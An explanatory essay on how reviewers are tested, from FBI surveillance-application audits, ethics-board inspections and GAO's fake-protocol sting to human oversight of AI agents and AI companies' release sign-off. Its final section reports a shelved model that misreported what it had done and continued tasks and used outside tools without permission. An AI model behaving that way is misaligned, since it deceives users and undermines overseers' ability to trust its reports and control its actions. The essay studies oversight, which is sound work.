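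The supervisor therefore also signs off, before the judge does. The supervisor's sign-off matters more for accuracy, because the supervisor is supposed to check the application against the evidence, while the judge rules on the application.

### What the auditors found

Between October 2014 and September 2019, the FBI submitted 3,399 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches of US persons. The auditors picked 29 of them from eight field offices and asked for their Woods Files, which are meant to document the support for each factual claim in an application. The FBI could not find the original file for four, and in three of those cases it did not know whether one had ever existed. Each of the other 25 files lacked support for some of the claims in its application. The auditors noted an average of about 20 possible problems per application, ranging from fewer than five to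 about 65.

The court then ordered the government to assess the errors, and FBI lawyers rechecked all 29 applications against the Woods Files and the bureau's other records. The Justice Department notified the court of 209 errors in 27 of the applications. The auditors had flagged 162 of these in their notes, and the FBI's lawyers found the rest. In a separate 209 instances, the Woods File lacked adequate support for a claim, but the FBI later found support elsewhere. In total, the 29 applications contained more than 400 rule violations.

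The FBI also checked whether it still had the Woods Files for more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. At least 183 files were missing, destroyed or incomplete. The FBI had no rule on where agents should keep the files or for how long, and some probably disappeared when an agent changed offices or a case closed.

That is less than 3% of the files, compared with four out of 29, or 14%, in the auditors' sample. If the true rate were 3%, a random sample of 29 would include four or more such files only about 1% of the time. The auditors did not choose files at random, so they may have come across unusually careless offices. But the field offices reported on their own files, in many different formats, and DOJ OIG regarded 183 as a minimum.

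### Minor errors or a failed check

The FBI stressed that few of the facts were wrong. The first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual claims, and the FBI and the Justice Department found errors in 64, or 2.4%. The department judged four of the 209 errors in all 29 applications to be material, meaning they could have influenced the judge's decision on probable cause. It concluded that none of the errors invalidated a finding of probable cause.

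Both sides' figures could be right because they were counting different things. An average application in that first group made about 190 factual claims. If 2.4% of claims were wrong, it would contain between four and five errors, and very few applications would contain none, even though nearly every claim was correct.

The share of applications that fail depends even more on what counts as failure.

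| What counts as failure | Who judged | Applications that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Woods Procedures | Auditors | 29 of 29 |
| An error reported to the court | Justice Department | 27 of 29 |
| A material error | Justice Department | 3 of 29 |
| An error that undid probable cause | Justice Department | 0 of 29 |

The applicant's own lawyers applied the last three tests. They had each full application in front of them and may have judged fairly, but some of their decisions look generous. One application said that the target had returned from the country whose spying worried the FBI, when the supporting document named a country on a different continent. The department classed this error as non-material, along with errors as trivial as quoting "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready".

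The auditors also read 34 reports from earlier internal reviews, in which FBI and Justice Department lawyers had identified about 390 problems, mostly in other applications, and judged none of them material. If those problems had been as serious as the 209, one would expect about seven to be material. The mix of problems may have been different, but the FBI had also not been asking the Justice Department to decide whether the errors that FBI lawyers found were material.

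DOJ OIG did not judge materiality itself. It argued that frequent errors of any size showed the check had failed, and that later errors might be serious. It also objected to an FBI press statement that described the non-material errors as including misspelled words and slight date inaccuracies. Of the 201 such errors known at the time, 124 were of other kinds, such as unsupported facts and information attributed to the wrong source. The FBI denied tolerating errors and said it had discussed materiality because the court had ordered it to. That fairly answers the complaint about its public statements, but it does not explain why supervisors had signed off on the errors.

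The auditors could not establish how carefully the supervisors had reviewed the cases. The files generally contained no comments to the agent and no sign that the supervisor had traced a claim to its source document. The only record of the review was a signature on a form. The auditors also worried that supervisors' familiarity with their cases might lead them to accept a claim because it sounded right.

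Some field offices thought the exercise misguided. One complained that it diverted effort into "picture perfect Woods binders" supporting every fact, whether or not it was material to probable cause. Documenting trivial facts does take time away from important ones, but field staff could not always tell the two apart. They told the auditors 30 times that something was not an error when the Justice Department later decided that it was. One field office dismissed an omission as "subjective", and the department later classed it as material.

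### What the judge could not see

The audit followed an investigation of four applications to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The court had approved all four, but in December 2019 the inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in them.

The FBI had relied partly on reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. The Woods Procedures required the agent on the case to check the description of Steele's reliability with the agent who handled him, but the FBI had no record that anyone did. The description wrongly implied that prosecutors had considered his past reporting reliable enough to use in court. His handling agent later said that he would not have approved it. After the first application, the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted his reports on several critical points, but the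 FBI continued to rely on those reports when it applied for renewals. The Justice Department later concluded that at least two of the four applications had lacked probable cause.

A judge could not have discovered any of this by reading the applications more carefully. In one of the four material errors in the later audit, an application included the target's statements of support for a particular organization but left out evidence that he had made them to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. Nothing in the application would have prompted the judge to question whether he was a supporter.

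A suspicious judge or staff attorney can ask for more facts, but the same agents supply the answers, so asking may make an application longer and more persuasive without making it more accurate. Between 2016 and 2019 the court changed roughly a quarter of applications. Its judges were evidently reading them, but neither the changes they required nor the time they spent could show that the underlying evidence was sound.

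The court can make the applicant check its facts better. After the Page report, it ordered the government to explain how it would ensure accuracy and appointed an outside expert to assess the reply. The expert thought the FBI's plan was insufficient, and the FBI added more measures. But the court still depended on the FBI's account of its own progress. In November 2020 the Justice Department told the court that the FBI had accounted for all its Woods Files, without saying how many it had needed to rebuild.

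The FBI's new rules took effect in July 2021. Woods Files are now normally electronic, and agents must mark each factual claim that needs support. Supervisors must check every claim against its supporting document and attest that the FBI has given the Justice Department's lawyers any information that might cast doubt on probable cause. The agent who knows the case now swears to the facts, instead of a manager at headquarters.

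The Justice Department has also stopped telling field offices in advance which applications its accuracy reviews will cover. DOJ OIG closed five of its ten recommendations when it published the audit in September 2021. The FBI was still considering whether someone independent of the investigation should check the Woods File before an application goes to the court. The bureau said that messages from its leaders had significantly improved compliance, but it gave no error rates.

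### What an audit can and cannot show

An audit can find errors that nobody noticed at the time, but it is limited by the records it uses. The auditors compared each application with its Woods File and did not look for relevant facts that the FBI had left out. An agent could therefore have documented every claim and still misled the court by omitting a relevant fact. The Woods Procedures have the same gap, since they require support for the claims in an application but do not address whether the application is complete.

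The Page investigation went further and compared the applications with other information the FBI held. This takes much longer, and the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Since May 2020 the Justice Department has conducted its own completeness reviews on a sample of applications, including 42 in the six months to February 2021.

The 29 applications included both terrorism and spying cases, in roughly the same proportions as the full set, but DOJ OIG chose them by judgment and warned that the results could not be projected onto the rest. Even in a random sample of 29, finding none that lacked probable cause would be compatible with nearly 10% of the 3,399 applications, or more than 300, lacking it. The Page applications are also a poor guide to the usual rate, because they came from one politically contentious investigation.

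An audit of approved cases also counts only the errors the reviewer missed. If the supervisors had corrected 2,000 errors before signing the 29 forms, the 209 that remained would mean they had caught about 90%. If they had corrected none, the files could look the same, because they contained no record of corrections. The supervisors' catch rate therefore cannot be calculated, although an average of seven errors per application is far from "scrupulously accurate" either way. Auditing only approved applications also does not show how many sound ones a reviewer refused.

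The audit does not measure how well the judges reviewed applications, because they would have had no way to see most of the 209 mistakes. They could have caught some, such as a claim that contradicted another part of the application. A defender of the court can reasonably blame the FBI and its supervisors. But the audit weakens the defense that the government screens out weak applications, because it found that an important part of the screening did not work as designed.

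### How the government inspects ethics boards

Institutional review boards face a similar problem, because much of what they know about a study comes from the researcher. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) inspect the boards, and GAO examined the two agencies' records for 2010 to 2021.

The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, covering about 13% of the organizations whose boards it oversees. OHRP completed about seven a year, and at that rate it would need more than 200 years to visit every organization once. But OHRP's inspections are more thorough. Its staff review documents for 30 to 50 studies and watch one or two board meetings, whereas an FDA inspector looks at no more than three studies.

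The FDA found nothing that called for regulatory action in 96% of its inspections, while OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections. These rates are hard to compare. The FDA's 96% includes inspections that found objectionable practices too minor for regulatory action. OHRP also reviews more studies in each inspection, so it has more chances to find a violation, and its 52% comes from only 29 inspections.

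GAO also found that 7% of the FDA's inspections of independent boards led to regulatory action, compared with 4% of all its inspections. The FDA uses a risk-based tool to decide which boards to inspect, so the ones it visits may not be typical, and the higher rate doesn't necessarily confirm the fear that boards funded by fees are less careful.

Choosing the right boards to audit is difficult because both agencies rely partly on figures that the boards report about themselves. In each of 96 organizations, all the boards reported reviewing the same number of studies. One organization with eight boards reported their combined total under each board, which made each one look about eight times as busy as it was. OHRP did not verify the figures.

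Most inspections concern procedure, so a board with perfect minutes could still approve a dangerous study. The most common faults cited in the FDA's formal letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. SACHRP (2023), a committee that advises the health department on research ethics, acknowledges that inspections tend to emphasize what is easy to measure, such as whether enough members attended a meeting. It describes inspections, accreditation and training as "proxies for quality and effectiveness".

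Inspectors do sometimes examine the substance of a decision. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial at 22 American sites compared higher and lower levels of oxygen for premature babies, both within the accepted range, to find which better prevented an eye disorder that can cause blindness. Fewer babies in the lower-oxygen group developed the disorder, but more died.

OHRP investigated the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site, and concluded in 2013 that its board had approved consent forms that omitted some reasonably foreseeable risks. Unlike the judges in the Page case, the board could have spotted this defect by comparing the consent form with the planned treatment. It was less clear which risks counted as reasonably foreseeable. OHRP put its enforcement action on hold while it wrote guidance on the question, and was still finalizing it in January 2023.

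Measuring whether boards protect people is harder still, because participants' safety also depends on researchers, sponsors, hospital staff and luck. The health department considered collecting reports of medical problems from all studies in one database, which officials thought might let them compare boards. It dropped the idea after many people questioned whether the results would be valid.

Progress since the 2023 report has been slow. As of May 2026, GAO listed all four of its recommendations as open, two of them partly addressed, and had recorded no action after June 2024. The FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect in 2023 and 2024. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting all boards that often would take more than 300 routine inspections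 a year, about three times the current number.

The agencies formed a working group and consulted experts on how to measure how well boards protect participants, but they had not adopted a measure by GAO's latest update. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, from the US philanthropic organization Arnold Ventures, calls on Congress to make the health department develop one. GAO's suggested methods include audits of board meetings by members of other boards, surveys of participants, and mock protocols that test whether a board notices the ethical problems in them.

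## Planted defects, duplicate reviews and experiments on reviewers

GAO had already used one of the methods it suggested, submitting a mock protocol. Between January 2008 and March 2009, its investigators invented a medical device, a company to sell it and a doctor to run the trial, and asked three real ethics boards for permission to test the device on women. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes the operation. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the transcript of a March 2009 hearing, names the boards.

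### A litre of unidentified gel

The device was a gel called Adhesiabloc, which was supposed to reduce the internal scarring that can follow abdominal surgery. An assistant would pour a litre of it into the patient's abdomen while the surgeon was out of the room. The protocol left 97.5% of the gel's contents unidentified and cited animal studies that had never taken place. The investigators had no medical expertise and took their material from the internet. They forged a CV and a medical licence for the doctor. Bart Stupak, the congressman who chaired the hearing, said the study was modelled on a real one, for a product that the FDA withdrew after deaths and infections among patients.

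GAO searched online for independent boards and chose three whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome than others'. Two of them refused the protocol. At Fox, the manager stopped it before it reached the board and told GAO that the gel might cause infection or even sepsis. Argus's board voted unanimously to reject it, and one member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Argus had also asked who made the gel, where the operations would take place and who would take the tissue samples.

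The third board, Coast, approved the trial by seven votes to none. Its main request was for a consent form that a fifth-grader could read. The lead reviewer called the gel "probably very safe". One doctor questioned whether the FDA had cleared the device for sale, as the application claimed, but emailed the other members that the answer would not affect the recommendation. Nobody searched the FDA's public database, which had no record of the device. The chair later told congressional staff that she had relied on the recommendation and voted without reading the full protocol.

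Official counts could have made these boards look different. They would show that Coast required changes before it approved the study. GAO withdrew its protocol from Fox and Argus after they rejected it but before any further review, so a count of final decisions might have left out both rejections.

Coast's earlier voting record might have shown whether this approval was typical. At the hearing, Diana DeGette, a member of the subcommittee, suggested that Coast had reviewed 352 protocols since 2002. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, said he didn't know the number. He understood that Coast had declined some protocols but didn't know how many. DeGette asked him to send the figures later, so the exchange did not establish Coast's approval rate.

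FDA inspectors had visited Coast several times. In March 2008, seven months before the vote, the agency sent Coast a warning letter because its previous chief executive had assigned an expedited review to someone with only a high school education. The inspectors had found a real fault in the choice of reviewer, but not in how the full board judged a study.

In a second operation, GAO set up a fake ethics board, with a mailbox for an office and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!". A real company asked the board to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery, and a research coordinator later gave the low price and quick turnaround as the reasons. GAO told the company that it couldn't take the work. The health department also registered the fake board, whose president was a dog, according to Stupak. It approved the fake device company's "assurance" too. Researchers need an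 assurance, which is a formal promise to follow federal rules, before they can receive federal funds. By law the department must consider whether the boards named in an assurance are adequate, but the head of its research protection office said he would need more staff to do so.

One of the boards that refused the protocol told GAO that the assurance number on the company's website had made the company look legitimate. Coast treated the supposed FDA clearance as proof that the gel needed no further risk assessment. Both boards gave weight to another body's approval without checking its basis.

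### What one approval out of three establishes

Coast's approval shows that at least one working board, with five doctors among its members, would approve a dangerous study, but not how many others would. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports an estimate of about 10,000 boards in the United States. Even if GAO had picked its three boards at random, one approval in three would give a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 91% for the share of boards that would approve the study. GAO instead chose boards with light paperwork, which may also be less careful. Gregory Kutz, who led the investigation, told the hearing that he couldn't say whether the results were isolated cases or signs of a much wider problem.

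A single miss isn't enough to estimate Coast's own catch rate either, because a board that caught nine in ten such proposals would still approve one in ten. The way Coast approved the study is more damaging than the result. Once Congress began asking questions, a team at Coast needed three or four hours to discover that the company and the doctor's licence were fake. The licence was dated 1990, and Virginia requires doctors to renew theirs every two years. Coast could have detected these defects but didn't look for them.

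Coast maintained, however, that its medical review of the gel had been adequate. Dueber brought a toxicology report, prepared the day before the hearing, that found no scientific basis for calling the ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. Stupak answered that no expert could vouch for a gel when 97.5% of it was unknown. Joanne Less of the FDA pointed out that a real trial of such a risky device would also have needed the agency's permission. That is a fair defence of the system as a whole, but a dishonest company could have skipped that step, and Coast's reviewers had already accepted a false claim about the FDA.

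GAO sent no sound protocol alongside the bad one, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. Fox and Argus might have been refusing everything, though the specific faults they raised make that unlikely. Two of the three boards caught the safety defects, but all three accepted the forged CV and licence without question. A single catch rate for "defective proposals" would have hidden that shared weakness.

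### Sending one proposal to several committees

GAO's test was also a duplicate review, in which several committees judge the same proposal. This method doesn't require planted defects or a known right answer. If committees reach different decisions on the same proposal, the outcome must depend partly on which committee reviews it.

Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research*, used duplicate reviews to test the committees that approve animal experiments at American universities and colleges. They selected 50 committees at random, obtained three recently reviewed protocols from each, removed identifying details and sent each protocol to a second committee. Agreement between the first and second reviews was no better than chance, even for experiments that would cause pain or kill the animals.

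When approval rates are this high, agreement between reviewers has to be compared with chance. Two committees that each approved 95% of proposals at random would still agree about 90% of the time, almost always because both said yes. A 90% agreement rate might therefore show nothing about the reviewers' judgment.

A British study found slightly more agreement among committees that review medical studies. *Consistency in Decision Making by Research Ethics Committees* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006) compared decisions on 18 applications, each of which went to three committees in the same region. All three committees agreed on 11 of them. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though with only 18 applications the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.73.

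The Health Research Authority, which coordinates England's research ethics committees, now routinely runs exercises called Shared Ethical Debate, in which many committees review the same application and staff compare the minutes. In *Measuring Inconsistency in Research Ethics Committee Review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) identified the main themes in two of these exercises and calculated what share of each committee's points fell under them. The share averaged 23% in one exercise and 35% in the other, so most of the points a committee raised were, on average, outside the most widely shared concerns. Those points were not necessarily wrong, since a committee might be the only one to notice a real problem.

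High agreement between duplicate reviews doesn't by itself show that either was substantive, since two committees that approved everything without scrutiny would agree on every proposal. When committees disagree, duplicate review can't show which was right unless someone knows what was wrong with the proposal.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Dueber told the hearing that nobody had ever submitted a fraudulent study to Coast before. He meant this as an excuse, but psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss things that are rare.

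Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects on a screen, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, though the tools were no harder to see. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they report a find.

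Haste may explain part of the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the extra misses largely disappeared when volunteers could take back their last answer. But the volunteers were not professionals, and trained people working at their normal pace also miss more when targets are rare.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

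Anyone who plants defects has to allow for this difference. A tester who fills a reviewer's queue with bad proposals makes defects common, so the reviewer will probably catch a larger share of them than usual, and the measured catch rate will be too high. The size of the effect may not carry over from image searches to protocol reviews, because a protocol reviewer has to reason about what is missing as well as notice what is there. But a committee that has seen only honest applicants for years has good reason to expect the next one to be honest too.

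### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports routinely use planted defects. Their X-ray machines can add the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. Screeners who report the threat see a message that it was a test, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed it.

This gives managers a record of how many threats each screener catches. It also makes threats seem less rare, which should counteract the effect Wolfe and his colleagues found, and gives screeners feedback they would almost never get from real bombs.

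Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, examined when the records are good enough to judge one person. They recommended pooling results over time, because a few images are too small a sample to judge anyone. They also recommended using a large, representative library of threats and taking each image's difficulty into account, since a knife seen edge-on in a cluttered bag is much harder to spot than a pistol lying flat. Without that allowance, a good screener who got difficult images could look worse than a poor one.

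The images test only the person watching the X-ray screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US Department of Homeland Security teams had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches. A checkpoint can therefore have attentive X-ray screeners and still miss nearly every banned item.

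### People checking the work of AI systems

Researchers have recently run many experiments on people who check AI output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight should be judged by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

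Studies commonly find that people who see an AI's answer first tend to adopt it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

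The radiologists might have done better if they had rated the image before seeing the machine's suggestion, because a reviewer who has written down a view can compare it with the machine's. But this takes more time and removes much of the reason for using the machine.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. This makes sense if people are poor at telling when to overrule a system that is usually right.

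A better system also gives its overseer fewer errors to find. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with the help of AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better system put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse one. He argued that people with a good assistant have less reason to pay attention. The experiment covered only job applications, and it was too short to show how someone would behave after a year of nearly faultless output.

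*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked programmers who review code written by AI agents and found that most of those whose behaviour changed over time approved more and scrutinised less. But the approval records don't show which code was faulty, so approvals may also have risen because the agents improved.

People who notice an error may still let it through if reporting it takes extra effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment in which some participants had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an AI suggestion as wrong. Those participants accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. Utah's warrant software asks judges for a reason only when they refuse a warrant, which gives them a similar incentive to approve.

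Time limits can make full checking impossible. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others felt they did better by looking for the system's weak spots or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops were meant to improve software design, not to measure catch rates, but they suggest that a reviewer who checks a well-chosen sample may be more useful than one who rushes through everything.

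In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert bugs into code and compared how well people and AI models found them. The models caught more bugs than the paid human reviewers but also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with a model made fewer of these false reports than the model did alone.

### Testing approvers with blocked errors

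Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose making such tests routine at banks. Hsu used to run the US agency that supervises national banks. Their draft covers AI agents that prepare actions such as loan applications or payments, and grades each agent by how much it does on its own.

In the second of the grades that allow an agent to act, a person approves every material action. To claim this grade under the proposal, a bank needs approval records showing that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes, not just software with an approval button. If reviewers approve by reflex, the bank must classify the agent one grade higher, as a system that works alone and asks for help when it needs it.

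Hsu and colleagues suggest checking this with what they call habituation testing:

1. The tester adds a plausible but materially wrong action to the agent's ordinary requests.
2. The reviewer sees it in the usual place and approves, edits or rejects it.
3. The software blocks the action, whatever the reviewer decides, so that it has no effect.
4. The tester records whether the reviewer caught the error.

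For example, an agent that fills in loan applications might present one with an applicant's annual income entered as her monthly income. A reviewer who compares the figure with the payslip will notice the error, but one who has approved the last 200 applications without a problem may miss it. The test does not affect anyone's loan.

Planting defects in approval requests applies the airport screening technique to paperwork. Unlike a time log, it can distinguish a fast expert from someone who never looked. It could also keep reviewers alert, since they would know that any request might be a test.

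The proposal is a working draft and reports no results. Hsu and colleagues say they don't know what catch rate should count as good enough, or whether the threshold should differ between kinds of work. They also ask whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. A reviewer could, for instance, learn to spot planted errors if the software always got the same field wrong. Banks would also have a reason to plant easy errors, because failing the test could put their agent in a riskier grade. An independent tester would help, and the proposal includes an assurance level in which an outside assessor runs the tests.

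### The costs and limits of planting defects

Dueber said that Coast had spent over $100,000 defending itself and would have to lay off at least five people. Most of that came from answering Congress after a failed test. Fox and Argus only had to review one more protocol, and Kutz said that every board except Coast charged for the review. Being tested is therefore a small burden for a reviewer who catches the defect, though a board with unpaid members would lose time that real applicants need.

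He also called the operation a fraud and reported it to law enforcement, arguing that the government may deceive people only when it has grounds to suspect a crime. He would have preferred a conference of regulators and industry leaders. A conference might have produced better rules, but it would almost certainly not have revealed that Coast's chair voted without reading the protocol.

GAO took some care to limit the damage its deception could do. It never made the gel, it destroyed the papers that the real company had sent to its fake board, and it didn't apply for federal research money, which might have displaced a genuine applicant. Even so, the FDA believed Coast's complaint and, according to Kutz, was already talking to a US attorney about pursuing the fake company. Officials who might investigate a planted proposal need to know about it or have a quick way to find out.

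Secret tests can also damage trust between reviewers and their employers. A workable compromise is to tell reviewers that tests happen but not when, as airports do. This makes the tests less realistic, because reviewers may look harder. The extra attention is a benefit if testing is permanent, but a month-long test will overstate the usual catch rate. Hsu and colleagues add that staff need protection from employers who use the results to punish them. Reviewers who fear punishment would have good reason to reject anything doubtful, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

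Testers can plant only the defects they think of. GAO made its protocol easy to fault, so a board's approval was good evidence of weak review. Rejection was much weaker evidence of careful review, because a board that spots a litre of unidentified gel may still miss a subtle error in a dose calculation. Some of the worst defects are things missing from the file, such as the evidence that the FBI left out of its applications to monitor Carter Page. Planting a similar omission in a surveillance application would test whether anyone checks the file against the underlying evidence, but it would also mean lying to a court.

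The number of tests needed is the hardest limit to overcome. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted defects, the true catch rate could be from about 56% to 94%. Narrowing the range to ten points on either side takes about 60 tests. Someone who approves hundreds of an AI agent's actions every week could take 60 tests in a few months with little noticeable change in the work. The American teaching hospital in Chlebowski's study received 168 new protocols in a year, so 60 fakes would have made up more than a quarter of its board's workload, and defects would no longer have been rare. Spreading the fakes over five years would keep defects rare, but many of the board's members might have changed by the end.

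## What is publicly known about AI companies' release decisions

An ethics board may review well over a hundred protocols in a year, but an AI company releases only a handful of major models. With so few decisions, an approval rate would mean little, and nobody could test the reviewers by mixing in 60 fake models. Outsiders have to rely on the sign-off rules that companies publish and the decisions they choose to announce.

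*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, which tests AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the features that such policies share, but adds that each policy takes its own approach. OpenAI's arrangements therefore don't show who signs off a model at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI is still a good test case because it has published its sign-off rules and publicly shelved a model.

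### Who signs off a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in one of these areas if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented threat. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development as well.

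The sign-off works as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well the planned safeguards work and what risk remains.
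4. The advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI notes that the two reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy at the time, so reviewers at the two companies probably read similar kinds of evidence.

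The advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive signs off, and only the board can overrule him. He can reject the group's recommendation or decide without hearing from it, because OpenAI's rules don't allow the group to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision on what the group recommends.

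Once the advisory group has the Safeguards Report, it can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. It can't refuse outright, just as a single expedited reviewer at an American ethics board can't disapprove a study. The group could therefore have no refusals on record because the rules don't let it refuse. In practice, recommending safeguards that nobody has yet built would amount to a temporary refusal. But OpenAI also expects the group to try to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is an unusual expectation for a reviewer.

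Two later documents add to these rules without replacing them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. The framework refers to the 2025 procedure for the release decision itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research through internal use to release.

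OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its 2025 framework, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But when it released new models in November, it still classified them as High or Critical.

OpenAI has proposed stricter rules for training a model than for releasing one. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) Ideally, this documentation is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training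 team must reply to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. If the 2025 rules continue to govern releases, the head of safety will be able to stop a training run on their own but only advise against a release.

### The decisions outsiders can see

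The table sorts some recent releases by outcome. All of them date from September to November 2026.

| Refused or shelved | Approved with conditions | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra: full cyber capabilities only for a small group of testers | GPT-6 Sol |
| | GPT-6 Cyber: only for vetted customers at first | GPT-6 Luna |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol: extra safeguards and adjusted refusals | |
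| | Google's Gemini 4 Argon: restricted access at first | |

OpenAI announced the decisions about its own models, and Google announced the decision about Argon. OpenAI's rules gave management the final decision in each of its cases. The announcements don't reveal whether the advisory group recommended the outcome or whether the chief executive followed its advice.

Some of these release conditions may not have come from a reviewer. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which OpenAI first gave to a small group of vetted customers. A company would probably plan from the start to sell such a product only to security professionals. Google may have limited access to Argon because a reviewer insisted, or because it was short of computing capacity. A limit counts as a material change only if the review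 caused it, and outsiders can't see what each model's developers first proposed.

The case for a real condition is stronger for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed it as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then withheld the full capability from most customers, some of whom would presumably have paid for it.

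GPT-6.2 gives the clearest sign of a correction. Before release, OpenAI found that the two GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into misbehaving, so it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. This account comes from the company's safety report, as quoted in thezvi's AI blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The developers might have made the change without any reviewer asking for it.

The distinction between the last two columns is also imprecise. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna presumably have safeguards too, so their place in the table depends as much on the attention OpenAI drew to conditions as on the number of conditions.

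### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, but said in late September that it would not. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to *The Wall Street Journal*. Jain said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, Jain said.

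Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, but does not name the person or body that made the decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product goes on sale.

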